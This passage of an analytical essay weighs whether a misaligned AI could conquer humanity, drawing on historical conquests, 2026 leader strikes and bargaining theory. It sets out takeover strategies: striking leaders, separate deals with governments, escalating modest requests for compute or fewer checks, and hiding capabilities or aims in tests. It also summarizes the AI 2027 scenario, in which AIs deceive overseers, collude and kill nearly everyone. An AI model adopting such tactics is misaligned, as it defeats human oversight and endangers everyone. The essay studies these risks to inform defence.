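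The last argument relies on power being proportional to population, which is doubtful. A society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, and with it the ability to use its remaining strength. In Peru the epidemic mattered mainly because it killed the emperor and set off a war over the succession. Kokotajlo accepts that disease could help the conquerors by spreading chaos. He once added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three histories of the conquests. The caveat seems right for Peru, at least.

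#### Local allies

By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors in the final assault on Tenochtitlan. Spaniards made up at most about one in eighty of his army. This looks more like a large coalition led by a tiny group than a tiny force beating an empire.

Kokotajlo answers that winning over the allies was the skill that mattered. This is a good answer, but it means Cortés's victory gives little reason to think that an AI could defeat humanity with a small force of its own. It gives more reason to worry about an AI that offers one group of humans help against another and keeps control after the fighting ends. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took over the whole region.

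#### Experience

Kokotajlo agrees that experience helped the conquerors and includes this in his explanation. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for decades. An AI would presumably have no experience of taking over a world. He suggests greater intelligence might give it the same benefits, but this is a guess. His three cases can't test it, because none of the conquerors was obviously cleverer than the people he conquered.

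#### Selection

The case I would press hardest is one that Kokotajlo raises himself, that he might have picked only the successes.

He replies that the conquistadors' few victories didn't follow many failed attempts, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas. But many other attempts did fail. Montejo failed twice in Yucatán, and the Mapuche beat the Spaniards for generations. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea to its rivals. The two great successes came against empires that had an emperor to seize and many enemies to recruit, and Afonso wanted only ports.

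The conquests show that a conqueror need not start out stronger than everyone else combined. They are weaker evidence that one blow would be enough, because even Cortés needed two years.

### Leaders seized or killed in 2026

Two campaigns in 2026 began with an attack on a head of state. On 3 January, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and took him out of the country. Caraota Digital's *¿Quién se queda a cargo en ausencia de Delcy Rodríguez?* reports that the supreme court ordered the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over his powers the same day, to ensure continuity of government and the defense of the nation.

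Her government then cooperated with the United States, which had seized her predecessor. RTVE's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela* (2026) reports that she has governed with President Trump's support, that relations have improved, and that the US secretary of state directs the changes in Venezuela from Washington. In late October she promised elections without giving a date. MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) adds that the US State Department expects her to leave the presidency in 2027.

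A single blow therefore seems to have succeeded in Venezuela, but without collapsing the state. The courts and ministries kept working, and the Americans gained influence through a successor who could give those institutions orders. The arrangement may also have made Venezuela more brittle. More than 300 days after the seizure, Rodríguez had not appointed a vice-president, so nobody held the office that normally stands in for an absent president under the constitution.

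Iran lost far more of its leadership and kept fighting. American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first hour of the war on 28 February. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) lists others killed that day, including the defense minister, the chief of the armed forces and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. The last two had taken up their posts only in June 2025, after Israel killed their predecessors.

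Iran had a procedure for replacing its supreme leader. News Ghana's *Khamenei Confirmed Dead, Iran's Leadership in Disarray After Strike* (2026) explains that an interim council takes power while an assembly of 88 clerics chooses a successor. It also relays early reports that orders were not getting through and that some commanders were staying away from their bases. Reports from the first hours of a war are not very reliable, but some confusion would be unsurprising. The assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 8 March, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026). Iran continued the war until mid-June, when it agreed a deal with the United States to halt the fighting.

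Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* describes six men, most of them current or former military commanders, who make the biggest decisions together. Iran had enough men with power of their own to carry on without Ali Khamenei. Before the war, it might have passed for one of Machiavelli's realms with a single master, since he had a court of 44,000 men and approved appointments throughout the state. The attacker had excellent intelligence and killed the right man, but misjudged how much depended on him.

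The strikes did harm the Iranian state. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that his absence from public view has left Iranians guessing at his plans. *Can Iran break its own deadlock?* (Hassan Al-Mustafa) describes an economy under a naval blockade and a leadership that knows it couldn't win a decisive military showdown. But this pressure came from months of war and blockade, not from the opening strike.

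Both states had a successor within about a week. In Venezuela the successor cooperated with the attacker, while in Iran the successors fought on, so removing the leader did not by itself determine whether resistance would end. Two cases can't show how likely each outcome is. They fit Schelling's reason for leaving an enemy's leaders alive, but whoever remains must also be willing to give up.

### Which loss would stop the others?

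Humanity has no office equivalent to Rodríguez's. The United Nations has 193 member states, and its secretary-general can't order any of their armies to surrender. Killing every official at its headquarters would cause great disruption, but the member states would still have their own governments and forces.

Nuclear weapons are much more concentrated, since only nine states have them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates how many warheads each state had in January 2026. The stockpile in the table covers warheads available for use, including deployed warheads, which are already on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

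| State | Stockpile | Deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9,745** | **4,012** |

Russia, the United States and France have another 2,442 retired warheads to dismantle, which brings the world total to 12,187. Russia and the United States have about 83 percent of the usable stockpile. If both arsenals vanished, seven other governments would still have 1,645 warheads under separate control.

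Several of these states have also prepared for a surprise attack. They keep some of their missiles on submarines, which an enemy would have to find before it could destroy them. By Kristensen and Korda's count, the United States has 14 such submarines, Russia 13, and Britain and France four each, though some are always under repair. China has missile submarines too, and India may occasionally send a few warheads to sea. China is also developing an early-warning system, apparently to make sure it could strike back after an attack. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the number of warheads on high alert at 2,100 to 2,200, nearly all Russian or American.

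Governments plan for the loss of their leaders as well. The United States' line of succession runs through 18 offices, and one of the officials stays away when the others gather. British prime ministers write sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if a nuclear attack destroys the government. Less formal systems may be weaker, especially where a ruler treats any obvious successor as a rival. But Iran shows that outsiders can easily underestimate how well a state will replace its leaders.

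These arrangements are better evidence that the nuclear states would survive a blow than that they could defeat an AI. Planners designed the forces to deter other states, which have cities and armies to lose. An AI might have no territory it cared about, and copies of it might be running in the defenders' own data centers, so a surviving submarine might have nothing useful to fire at. AI also now contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems, according to Kristensen and Korda, although analysts assume that its main role is in support work such as maintenance and training, not in decisions to launch.

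The nine arsenals are also a little less separate than the table suggests. The United States keeps roughly 100 to 120 bombs at bases in allied European countries but retains custody of them, so the allies could not use them if the American chain of command failed. Britain and France agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces while keeping them independent.

An AI could try to remove many leaders at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine nuclear-armed states had an 80 percent chance of giving up after losing its leaders, independently of the others. The chance that all nine would give up would be 0.8^9, or about 13 percent. At 95 percent per state, it would rise to about 63 percent, but if the same figure applied to all 193 UN members, about ten would still hold out on average.

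The assumption of independence matters more than the exact percentages. If governments gave up because they saw others surrender, or if the same weakness disabled all of them, the probability of a general collapse would be much higher. Ten small holdouts might also be too weak to matter. Still, the calculation shows that even an attacker that usually succeeds would struggle to control many separate successions by chance.

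In Machiavelli's terms, humanity looks much more like France than the sultan's realm. This makes it easier to enter than a united opponent, since an AI could probably find some government, firm or faction that wanted its help against a rival. Keeping control afterwards should be harder, because every surviving state could lead a new revolt. But Machiavelli's conqueror had trouble with the barons because he could neither satisfy nor exterminate them, and a sufficiently capable AI might be able to do either. It could also wait, as the Romans did, until nobody remembered being independent.

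## Whether humanity could be offered terms it would accept

In 1866 the Prussian prime minister, Otto von Bismarck, ended a war within weeks by leaving the loser reasonably satisfied, which Machiavelli's conqueror could not do.

On 3 July a Prussian army of about 221,000 men defeated an Austrian and Saxon army of roughly the same size at Königgrätz, in Bohemia. Austria lost between 31,000 and 43,000 of its 184,000 men, so most of the army got away. A second Austrian army had just beaten Prussia's ally Italy, and some of its troops were heading north. Austria could have fought on, but it signed preliminary peace terms on 26 July and a final treaty at Prague on 23 August.

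Bismarck mainly wanted Austria out of German politics. Austria had to accept the end of the German Confederation, a league of states over which it presided, and let Prussia organize northern Germany. It also paid an indemnity and gave up Venetia, which passed to Italy by way of France. The only land Prussia took from Austria was its share in the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein. King Wilhelm had wanted more, but Bismarck persuaded him that Prussia would be better off in future if Austria kept its place in Europe. Bismarck also wanted to settle quickly because neutral powers might step in.

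Hanover, which had fought on Austria's side, got no such offer. Prussia annexed the whole kingdom, and its king went into exile and never gave up his claim. His army had already surrendered in June, so his refusal made no difference.

Bismarck demanded more from France in 1870, insisting on Alsace and part of Lorraine after Sedan. The new French government refused to give up any territory, and the war went on. The demand for land may not be the only reason it continued, since the new government also had to establish its reputation.

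The terms do not have to be mild, either. After Austerlitz in 1805, Austria agreed to a truce within two days and made peace within a month. Napoleon took far more land from Austria than Bismarck later did, but he still left it an empire to keep. Austria attacked France again in 1809, whereas it never fought Prussia again after 1866. Two cases are not much evidence, but they suggest that harsh terms can end a war quickly without securing a lasting peace.

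### What an offer has to be worth

Political scientists use a bargaining model to explain when a losing side should give up. In its simplest form, the loser should accept an offer worth x to it if

x ≥ pV − c

where p is its chance of success if it fights on, V is what success would be worth, and c is the cost of fighting on. The cost only includes losses that surrender would avoid. All the numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

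Suppose a country values everything it has at 100 and has lost a big battle. If it fights on, it has a 30 percent chance of recovering, but the fighting does 20 worth of damage either way. Fighting on is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 20, or 10. If the winner demands only a tenth of what the country has, accepting leaves it with 90, so it should accept. It should also accept much worse terms, as long as they leave it with more than 10, which fits Austria's behavior in 1805.

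If the loser expects the winner to destroy it whatever it does, the winner's offer is worth nothing. Fighting also does the loser less additional harm, because its people expect to die anyway. If winning is worth 100 and fighting does 1 unit of harm, a 2 percent chance of success makes fighting worth 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1, which is better than the 0 from surrender. The low harm matters as much as the worthless offer, because if fighting did 20 units of harm that surrender would avoid, a 2 percent chance would not be worth taking.

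An AI seeking takeover might offer something in between, such as a comfortable life for everyone under its permanent control. If people valued that life at 40, and fighting gave them a 10 percent chance of winning but reduced the value of any outcome by 20, they should accept. Refusing would be justified only if their chance of winning were above 60 percent.

| Illustrative case | x | p | c | pV − c (V = 100) | Better choice |
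|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small demands | 90 | 30% | 20 | 10 | Accept |
| Comfort without control | 40 | 10% | 20 | −10 | Accept |
| Destruction | 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 | Fight |

An AI that wants everyone dead could offer humanity acceptable terms only by lying, while one that only wants control may have quite a lot to offer. The distinction between takeover and extinction therefore matters even more for surrender than for the attack.

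### Whether the winner would keep its word

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. He imagines two players who can either agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even chances. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so any split that gives each of them more than $30 is better for both.

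Fearon argues that such a range of bargains nearly always exists, and that leaders miss it mainly because they have private information about their strength and reasons to bluff about it, or because they can't trust each other to keep the bargain. He is less convinced by a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, because one side can usually pay the other or link the dispute to another issue.

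The problem of trust, which he calls a commitment problem, is worst when one side is getting stronger. Suppose controlling everything is worth 1 a year to humanity and each year counts for 10 percent less than the one before, so permanent control is worth 10. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 1. The AI has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 percent chance from next year on.

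If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1, or 6. If they wait, the AI can give them at most everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year it only has to match what they could then expect from a war, which is 0.1 × 10 − 1, or 0. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1. A permanent 70–30 split would be worth 7 to the humans and 3 to the AI, which is better than war for both, but the AI would have a strong reason to break it after a year. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

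A rising power can sometimes solve this by giving up part of its new strength. For instance, an AI might accept a limit on its computing power. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses giving AI agents ways to bind themselves to cooperate, but warns that rivals could then race to make incompatible commitments.

Surrender would make it even harder to hold an AI to its promises, because surrender shifts power to the AI. When Austria made peace in 1866, it kept an army that it could have used if Bismarck had come back with new demands. An AI that wants lasting control would have to take away humanity's means of winning that control back, and humanity would need those same means to enforce the terms.

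It can still be rational for the loser to accept a doubtful offer. Let q be the chance that the winner keeps its word. If the winner does, surrender brings the loser x and saves it c. Otherwise, the loser gets nothing. The loser should then accept if q(x + c) is at least pV. In the example of comfort without control, a q of 17 percent would be enough. If humanity's chance of winning were only 2 percent, a q of about 3 percent would be enough, so people who are nearly certain to lose can rationally accept a promise that they mostly disbelieve.

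Wolfhart Totschnig, a philosopher at Diego Portales University in Chile, has reached a similar conclusion. His *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warned that an AI might try to eliminate humans because it saw them as a threat to its existence. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reports his later argument that humanity should surrender without waiting for the AI to do the same, if the chance that the AI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold. The paper objects that a game with one turn each is too simple.

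More turns might not help, however. Fearon compares some enemies to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to fighting, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't make them cooperate, because the one who trusts wrongly is dead and can't retaliate.

### Goldstein's case for expecting war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to AI. He considers AIs that can reason strategically, have roughly human-level power and have goals that conflict with humanity's. He leaves out vastly stronger AIs because bargaining theory explains little about such one-sided conflicts. He thinks the AIs he considers could fight something like a civil war even if they were only loosely coordinated and had no government.

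He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. Nobody has fought such a war, and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory. AIs and humans might also draw different conclusions from the same data. He thinks many people would refuse to see AIs as agents and would put humanity's chance of winning at 100 percent. If war cost them 20, they would reject any offer worth less than 80.

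A devastating first blow might correct that overconfidence and so solve the information problem. But it would also make the commitment problem worse, because it would show people how little the AI had to fear from breaking its promises.

Goldstein also expects large and sudden shifts in power, as developers train AIs with more data and computing power and as AIs help to improve themselves. Some of the most likely subjects of negotiation would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI and being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it, so any compromise on these points would change what each side could demand next time.

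Goldstein's last cause of war is a lack of focal points. These are obvious limits, such as a river or the rule against using gas, that Schelling thought helped enemies keep a war limited. Goldstein imagines a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. Restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to show it too. Human enemies can reach that confidence partly because both have civilians and cities to protect. An AI may have neither, and the data centers it runs on may be inside human cities.

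This last argument looks weaker than the other two. Fearon considers the same kind of game and thinks two sides could easily solve it by talking if coordination were their only problem. An AI could presumably propose a limit in plain words, but humans would have more trouble believing that the AI would observe it, which brings back the commitment problem.

Goldstein suggests several ways to make peace more likely, including better measurement of what AIs can do, limits on how fast they improve, a place for them in democratic institutions, and even a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. A territory would give AIs something to lose, which humans could threaten if an AI broke an agreement.

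### The case for compromise

Fearon's model can also support a more hopeful view. War would hurt AIs too, so an AI without overwhelming power should prefer a good bargain to a gamble. If an AI had a 60 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and would lose 20 by fighting, it should accept any lasting deal worth more than 40. It might also get rich by trading lawfully, without risking a war that other AIs might not join. But if its chance of winning rose to 99 percent and its losses fell to 1, it would want at least 98, leaving humanity almost nothing.

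The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, thinks even a much stronger AI might show some restraint. He assumes it cares nothing for people and wants something they produce, such as zinc. If several AIs compete and people can flee from one to another, each has a reason to take less. If a single AI rules everyone, it still has a reason to leave people enough to keep producing, because taking everything now would reduce what it could take later.

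Thompson calls this taxation, and whether the AI prefers it depends on its patience. Suppose it could either seize 100 this year and 5 every year after, or collect 30 in tax every year. It would choose taxation if it valued next year's income at 74 percent or more of this year's. Even an AI with a single chance to steal might hold back, because people could refuse to produce more than they need to survive until it paid them in advance. Thompson thinks the worst outcome requires an AI that cares little about the future and that humans can't punish or escape.

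Thompson's argument is a useful correction to the idea that a misaligned AI must take everything. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. But the argument assumes that people produce something the AI couldn't get more efficiently by using their land, energy and materials itself. Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, replies that what humans add must also be worth more to the AI than the share of resources they need.

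In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people will give up at most the fraction of its output that depends on them, plus the fraction they could destroy if talks failed. If it would keep 90 percent of its output without human help, and people could destroy another 5 percent, it would leave them at most 15 percent of all resources. Both fractions probably shrink as AI improves, although he assumes this rather than proving it.

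He also points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. An agreement can therefore be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave people worse off than they were before AI. He accepts Matthew Barnett's point that an AI with modest wants would have little reason to harm people who only care about consumption. People who also want to be able to correct the AI are harder to satisfy.

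The case for compromise is therefore strongest for AIs that still need or fear people. It is also less reassuring about takeover than about extinction. Thompson's taxed population is alive and fairly productive, and may well have accepted the terms, but it has lost control of its future.

### Who could sign for humanity

Emperor Franz Joseph could make peace for Austria in 1866, and his armies stopped fighting when he did. Nobody has the authority to make peace for humanity. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it. The United Nations Security Council can issue some orders that bind member states, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and the UN Charter gives the Council no power to surrender its members' independence.

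An AI would probably need at least the nine states with nuclear weapons to sign, though it wouldn't need every state. Some of the nine would expect to lose more than others from the same terms, and each would have a reason to wait and see what its rivals did.

Even if leaders with the authority to accept terms signed them, others might not obey. In August 1945, Japanese officers tried to seize the recording of their emperor's surrender speech before it aired. Denmark surrendered within hours of the German invasion in April 1940, but its envoy in Washington, Henrik Kauffmann, later ignored his government and signed an agreement that let American forces defend Greenland.

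A surrender would be harder for an AI to secure if people knew that it could imitate a president's face and voice. Soldiers who received a real order to surrender might reasonably suspect a fake. They might also think that the AI had deceived or blackmailed the president, in which case they could disobey while believing they were loyal.

Firms usually obey the governments of the countries where they operate, but a large firm may operate in dozens of countries, and only some of their governments may have surrendered. Populations are even harder to bind to an agreement. People would differ widely in how much they valued life under an AI, and those who would rather die than accept it would see the offer as worthless. If 1 percent of people felt this way, they would number more than 80 million. Most of them could do little without an army, so they might make an AI's rule unpleasant without threatening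 it.

Humanity would face the same question about the other side. If it were fighting many AIs, or many copies of one, a promise from one of them might not bind the rest.

### Separate deals

Having no one who can sign for all of humanity protects it only if its members hold out together. In 1866 Prussia agreed to an armistice with Austria without consulting its ally Italy, and made separate treaties with Austria's allies in southern Germany. Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden also signed secret military alliances with Prussia that August. Less than five years later, all three were part of a German Empire under the Prussian king.

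An AI could approach governments in the same way. Suppose every government values success at 100, expects losses of 20 if it fights on, and has a 50 percent chance of success while all of them resist. Fighting on is worth 30 to each, so all of them should refuse an offer of 25. If a few leave and the chance falls to 30 percent, fighting on is worth only 10, and the rest should accept 25. The AI would need to make a better offer only to the first few. These numbers are again illustrative, and they leave out any punishment the remaining governments might threaten against one that left.

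In a related result, Mohseni finds that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups of people, the groups undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. People keep their bargaining power only if a single group, or a coalition that holds together, controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. Even then the benefit goes to that group, which might not share it with everyone else.

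Deals with firms would be harder to notice. A company that rents servers to an AI in return for money or research has signed an ordinary contract. The company and its government may never learn that the contract helped one side in a conflict.

Governments that saw others giving in might join forces. But an AI could strike one state very hard and then offer each of the others a private deal while they were still frightened.

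### Total aims behind modest requests

Echevarria reads Clausewitz's center of gravity as a concept for wars that aim at total defeat. But Austria gave up so quickly after losing at Königgrätz in 1866 partly because Bismarck's demands were limited. An AI attempting a takeover can't sincerely offer limited terms, so it has less reason to expect a quick victory.

One way around this is for the AI to demand complete control and be generous about everything else. Franz Joseph kept his empire when he lost his influence in Germany. Humanity would lose the power to decide its own future, but people might keep their homes, income and families. Whether those terms count as limited depends on how much people value governing themselves, and they have never had to weigh that for the whole species.

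A misaligned AI could instead hide its aim. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a common worry that an AI might behave well for a long time, then turn on people once it is strong enough. The paper proposes a legal form for AI agents that would let courts confiscate the assets of those that misbehave. This could help while courts are stronger than the AIs.

Mohseni shows why people may learn little from an AI's good behavior in tests. Every highly capable AI hides its ability if such AIs are not too common, people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and an AI expects to lose less by hiding than it would gain by continuing. Well-meaning AIs that want to keep working hide their ability too, so concealment doesn't show which AIs are dangerous. He recommends against making capability the only reason for a halt.

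A misaligned AI can also exploit the bargaining model by making a series of modest requests. If humanity would lose 20 in a war and only 3 by granting each request, no single request seems worth a war. After granting twenty requests, humanity has given up 60. Refusing makes sense only if people consider how each request would affect their chances in a later conflict, as well as what they would lose immediately.

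Czechoslovakia gave up its border regions to Germany in October 1938, after Hitler had called them his last territorial demand in Europe. Most of its fortifications were in those regions. When German troops marched on Prague the following March, the Czechs could no longer defend themselves and put up almost no resistance. An AI could similarly start by asking for more computing power or fewer checks on its work, and make its real demand only when humanity had almost no chance of resisting successfully.

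## Whether others come to the loser's aid

Czechoslovakia gave in to Hitler's demands in 1938 partly because no other country would fight for it. Its ally France joined Britain at Munich in accepting those demands, and the Soviet Union had promised help only if France helped first. Austria was also alone when it made peace in 1866, because France and Russia had stayed neutral.

Hope of rescue matters because it raises the loser's chance of success, which is p in the bargaining model. Suppose a beaten state values success at 100 and would lose 20 by fighting on. It has a 60 percent chance of recovering if an ally arrives and a 10 percent chance if none does. If r is the chance that the ally arrives, fighting on is worth

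100 × (0.6r + 0.1 × (1 − r)) − 20 = 50r − 10

The state should then refuse an offer worth 20 only if r is above 60 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but a winner has reason to try to influence the loser's friends as well as the loser.

In the winter of 1939–40, Finland held out against the Soviet Union while Britain and France prepared an expedition to help it. Norway and Sweden refused to let the troops cross, and Finland made peace in March. But isolated states don't always give up. Paraguay had no allies in its war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay (1864–70), but its dictator kept fighting until Brazilian troops killed him.

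Humanity has no outside ally, but any one state could hope for help from nearly two hundred others. Having many centers of gravity protects people only if an attack on one brings help from some of the others.

### Qin and its six rivals

In 260 BC the Chinese state of Zhao lost most of its army to its western neighbor, Qin. Qin then besieged Zhao's capital, but Zhao survived because two other states, Wei and Chu, sent armies that broke the siege in 257 BC. When Qin attacked again a generation later, no other state came to Zhao's aid.

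China then had seven major states, and Qin was the strongest. Its rivals could beat it when they fought together. In 247 BC a Wei prince led the troops of five states and drove Qin's army back to the pass that guarded its homeland. Qin then paid people at the Wei court to spread rumors about the prince, and the king of Wei dismissed him. A second coalition attacked in 241 BC and failed.

Qin conquered Han in 230 BC, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. The surviving states did little to help each other. Some soldiers from Zhao escaped and fought beside Yan's army, but Qin beat them too. Chu destroyed the first army Qin sent against it. That would have been a good moment for Qi to attack Qin, but Qi did nothing, because its chief minister had taken Qin's money and advised the king against helping his neighbors or preparing for war. When Qin's army arrived, Qi surrendered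 almost without fighting.

The stories about bribes come mainly from Sima Qian, who wrote over a century later under the dynasty that replaced Qin's, so he may have exaggerated them. But the six states had many other reasons to distrust each other. In 251 BC Yan invaded Zhao, hoping to take advantage of Zhao's losses against Qin. Qi was the farthest from Qin and had been at peace for decades while its neighbors fought.

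Clausewitz thought that several independent enemies would together be too strong to overthrow. Qin got around this by fighting the other six states separately, so it never had to find a center of gravity that they all shared. The final conquests took nine years, and Qin had been weakening its neighbors for more than a century before that. Qin's empire collapsed in 206 BC, after rebels had revived the old kingdoms, but another dynasty soon reunited China, and the six states never recovered lasting independence.

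### The East India Company

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a trading firm and ruled most of India by 1849. At Plassey in 1757, its commander Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, roughly two thirds of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Clive had already made a deal with one of the ruler's generals, Mir Jafar, who held back his troops during the battle and took the throne afterwards.

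Other Indian states recognized the danger. In 1780 Mysore, Hyderabad and the Marathas, the three strongest powers in central and southern India, joined forces against the East India Company. The Company gave Hyderabad back some territory, paid one of the Maratha leaders to stay out, and made peace with the rest of the Marathas in 1782. This left Mysore to fight alone, but it did well enough to end the war without losing land.

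By 1790 Hyderabad and the Marathas were fighting on the Company's side, and Mysore lost half its territory. In 1799 the Company and Hyderabad defeated Mysore for the last time while the Marathas stayed neutral. When the Company attacked two Maratha leaders in 1803, a third, Holkar, stayed out of the war because they were his rivals. He fought the Company alone the following year.

The Company also sold protection. It would station troops in a ruler's territory to defend him from his neighbors if he paid for them and stopped making treaties without its permission. Hyderabad accepted such an arrangement in 1798. Each ruler could reasonably think he was buying an ally, but the rulers' combined payments funded the army that took over the country.

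In 1857 much of the Company's Indian army rebelled, but soldiers from recently conquered Punjab helped the British defeat the rebels. The British government then took over from the Company and ruled for another ninety years.

The Company is probably a better precedent for an AI than Qin, because it first arrived as a useful business partner. A government that let an AI run its defenses against a rival country would make much the same bargain as Hyderabad did. But the Company needed nearly a century of wars and treaties after Plassey, and it could call on a powerful state at home.

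### How often states fail to unite

Many scholars of international relations have believed that such failures are exceptions. According to balance-of-power theory, states threatened by a rising power will ally against it or strengthen themselves until they can stop it. But the theory came mostly from the history of modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV and Napoleon.

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, checked the theory against more than two thousand years of history outside modern Europe and found no general tendency towards balance. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the eight case studies behind this result, two of which deal with Rome.

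| Group of states | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated the region before the Babylonians and Medes destroyed it |
| Greece and Persia | 5th century BC | Persia failed to conquer Greece |
| Mediterranean | Around 200 BC | Rome rose to dominate the whole sea |
| India | 600–232 BC | The Maurya empire took over most of the subcontinent |
| China | Up to 221 BC | Qin conquered all its rivals |
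| The Americas | AD 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, which Spain conquered |
| East Asia | AD 1300–1900 | China led the region for most of the period |

Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They use "hegemony" to mean that one state effectively controls another's foreign policy, as the Company controlled Hyderabad's.

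The theory of collective action offers part of an explanation for why states may not help each other against a rising power. Stopping that power benefits every state, including those that don't help, so each would like the others to do it. Suppose ten states would each lose 100 if an attacker won. A state that joins the defense loses 20 whatever the outcome, and reduces the attacker's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. That reduction is worth only 5 to the state, so it does better by staying out. But if all ten joined, the attacker's chance would fall by 50 points, and each state would be 30 better off than if none had joined.

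States may also be unsure who the main threat is. Resisting one strong power can help another, and a nearby enemy often looks more dangerous than a stronger one far away. The attacker can add to these problems by offering some states a share of the gains. Powerful people inside a state can also block reforms that would strengthen it, because they would lose from them.

The study's cases can't provide an overall rate of coalition failure, because its editors deliberately looked outside modern Europe, where balancing had its best-known successes. A coalition can also succeed without most of its potential members. The Greek monument to the victory over Persia names only 31 of the hundreds of Greek cities.

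The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the balance of power and concluded in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the evidence refutes the strong form of the theory. He thought a weaker form might hold, in which states respond to a rising power but don't necessarily stop it.

Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio's argument that Europe kept its balance of power because new powers from its edges, especially Russia and the United States, repeatedly joined in. Humanity lacks this advantage, because no outside power could help if every existing state failed to stop an AI.

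An AI might also be harder to dislodge than earlier conquerors. Empires grew larger and more stable as their rulers found better ways to govern and communicate over long distances. A coalition eventually defeated Assyria, but an AI that could run copies of itself as administrators in every province might prevent its subjects from ever forming one.

People today can learn about an attack on another continent within minutes, and an AI that wanted to rule everyone would threaten all governments at once. This should make a coalition easier to form than it was for Qin's rivals. But governments might not recognize the threat in time, since the United States and China might each worry more about the other's AI than about their own.

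### The *AI 2027* scenario

AIs are humanity's only plausible outside allies. If one AI turned on people, others might defend humanity, either because their developers had given them good values or because they had their own reasons to oppose the attacker.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this protection disappears. In the ending where AI companies keep racing, an American company called OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-5, and its Chinese rival DeepCent has a weaker one. Both AIs are misaligned, but they have different goals. DeepCent's AI realizes what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's position. It keeps this from humans, and in 2028 the two AIs agree to support each other's interests against them.

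Each AI then persuades its country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and the generals give the AIs more control over their forces to keep up. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal under which both countries will replace them with Consensus-1, a joint successor that will supposedly want everyone to flourish. International monitors watch the Americans install it. Consensus-1 actually serves a compromise between the two misaligned AIs' goals, and it has no rival left.

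Consensus-1 waits until 2030 before killing nearly everyone. The attack is quick, but the AIs have already spent two years making sure that nobody can come to the rescue. By then, robots run much of the economy, politicians depend on AI advice, and most people trust Consensus-1 because nothing bad has happened yet.

### Buterin's objection and Kokotajlo's answers

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this ending makes the AI's victory too easy. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though medicine in the scenario cures cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

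He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, fast warnings to infected people threefold, and modest improvements to the immune system by another factor of 1.5. Together these come to about 18-fold, and he puts the total reduction at perhaps 10- to 20-fold. He also expects developers with advanced AI to find the flaws in critical software before attackers can use them. Personal AIs could help people resist manipulation, and he thinks it would be enough at first to protect politicians, officials and other key decision makers.

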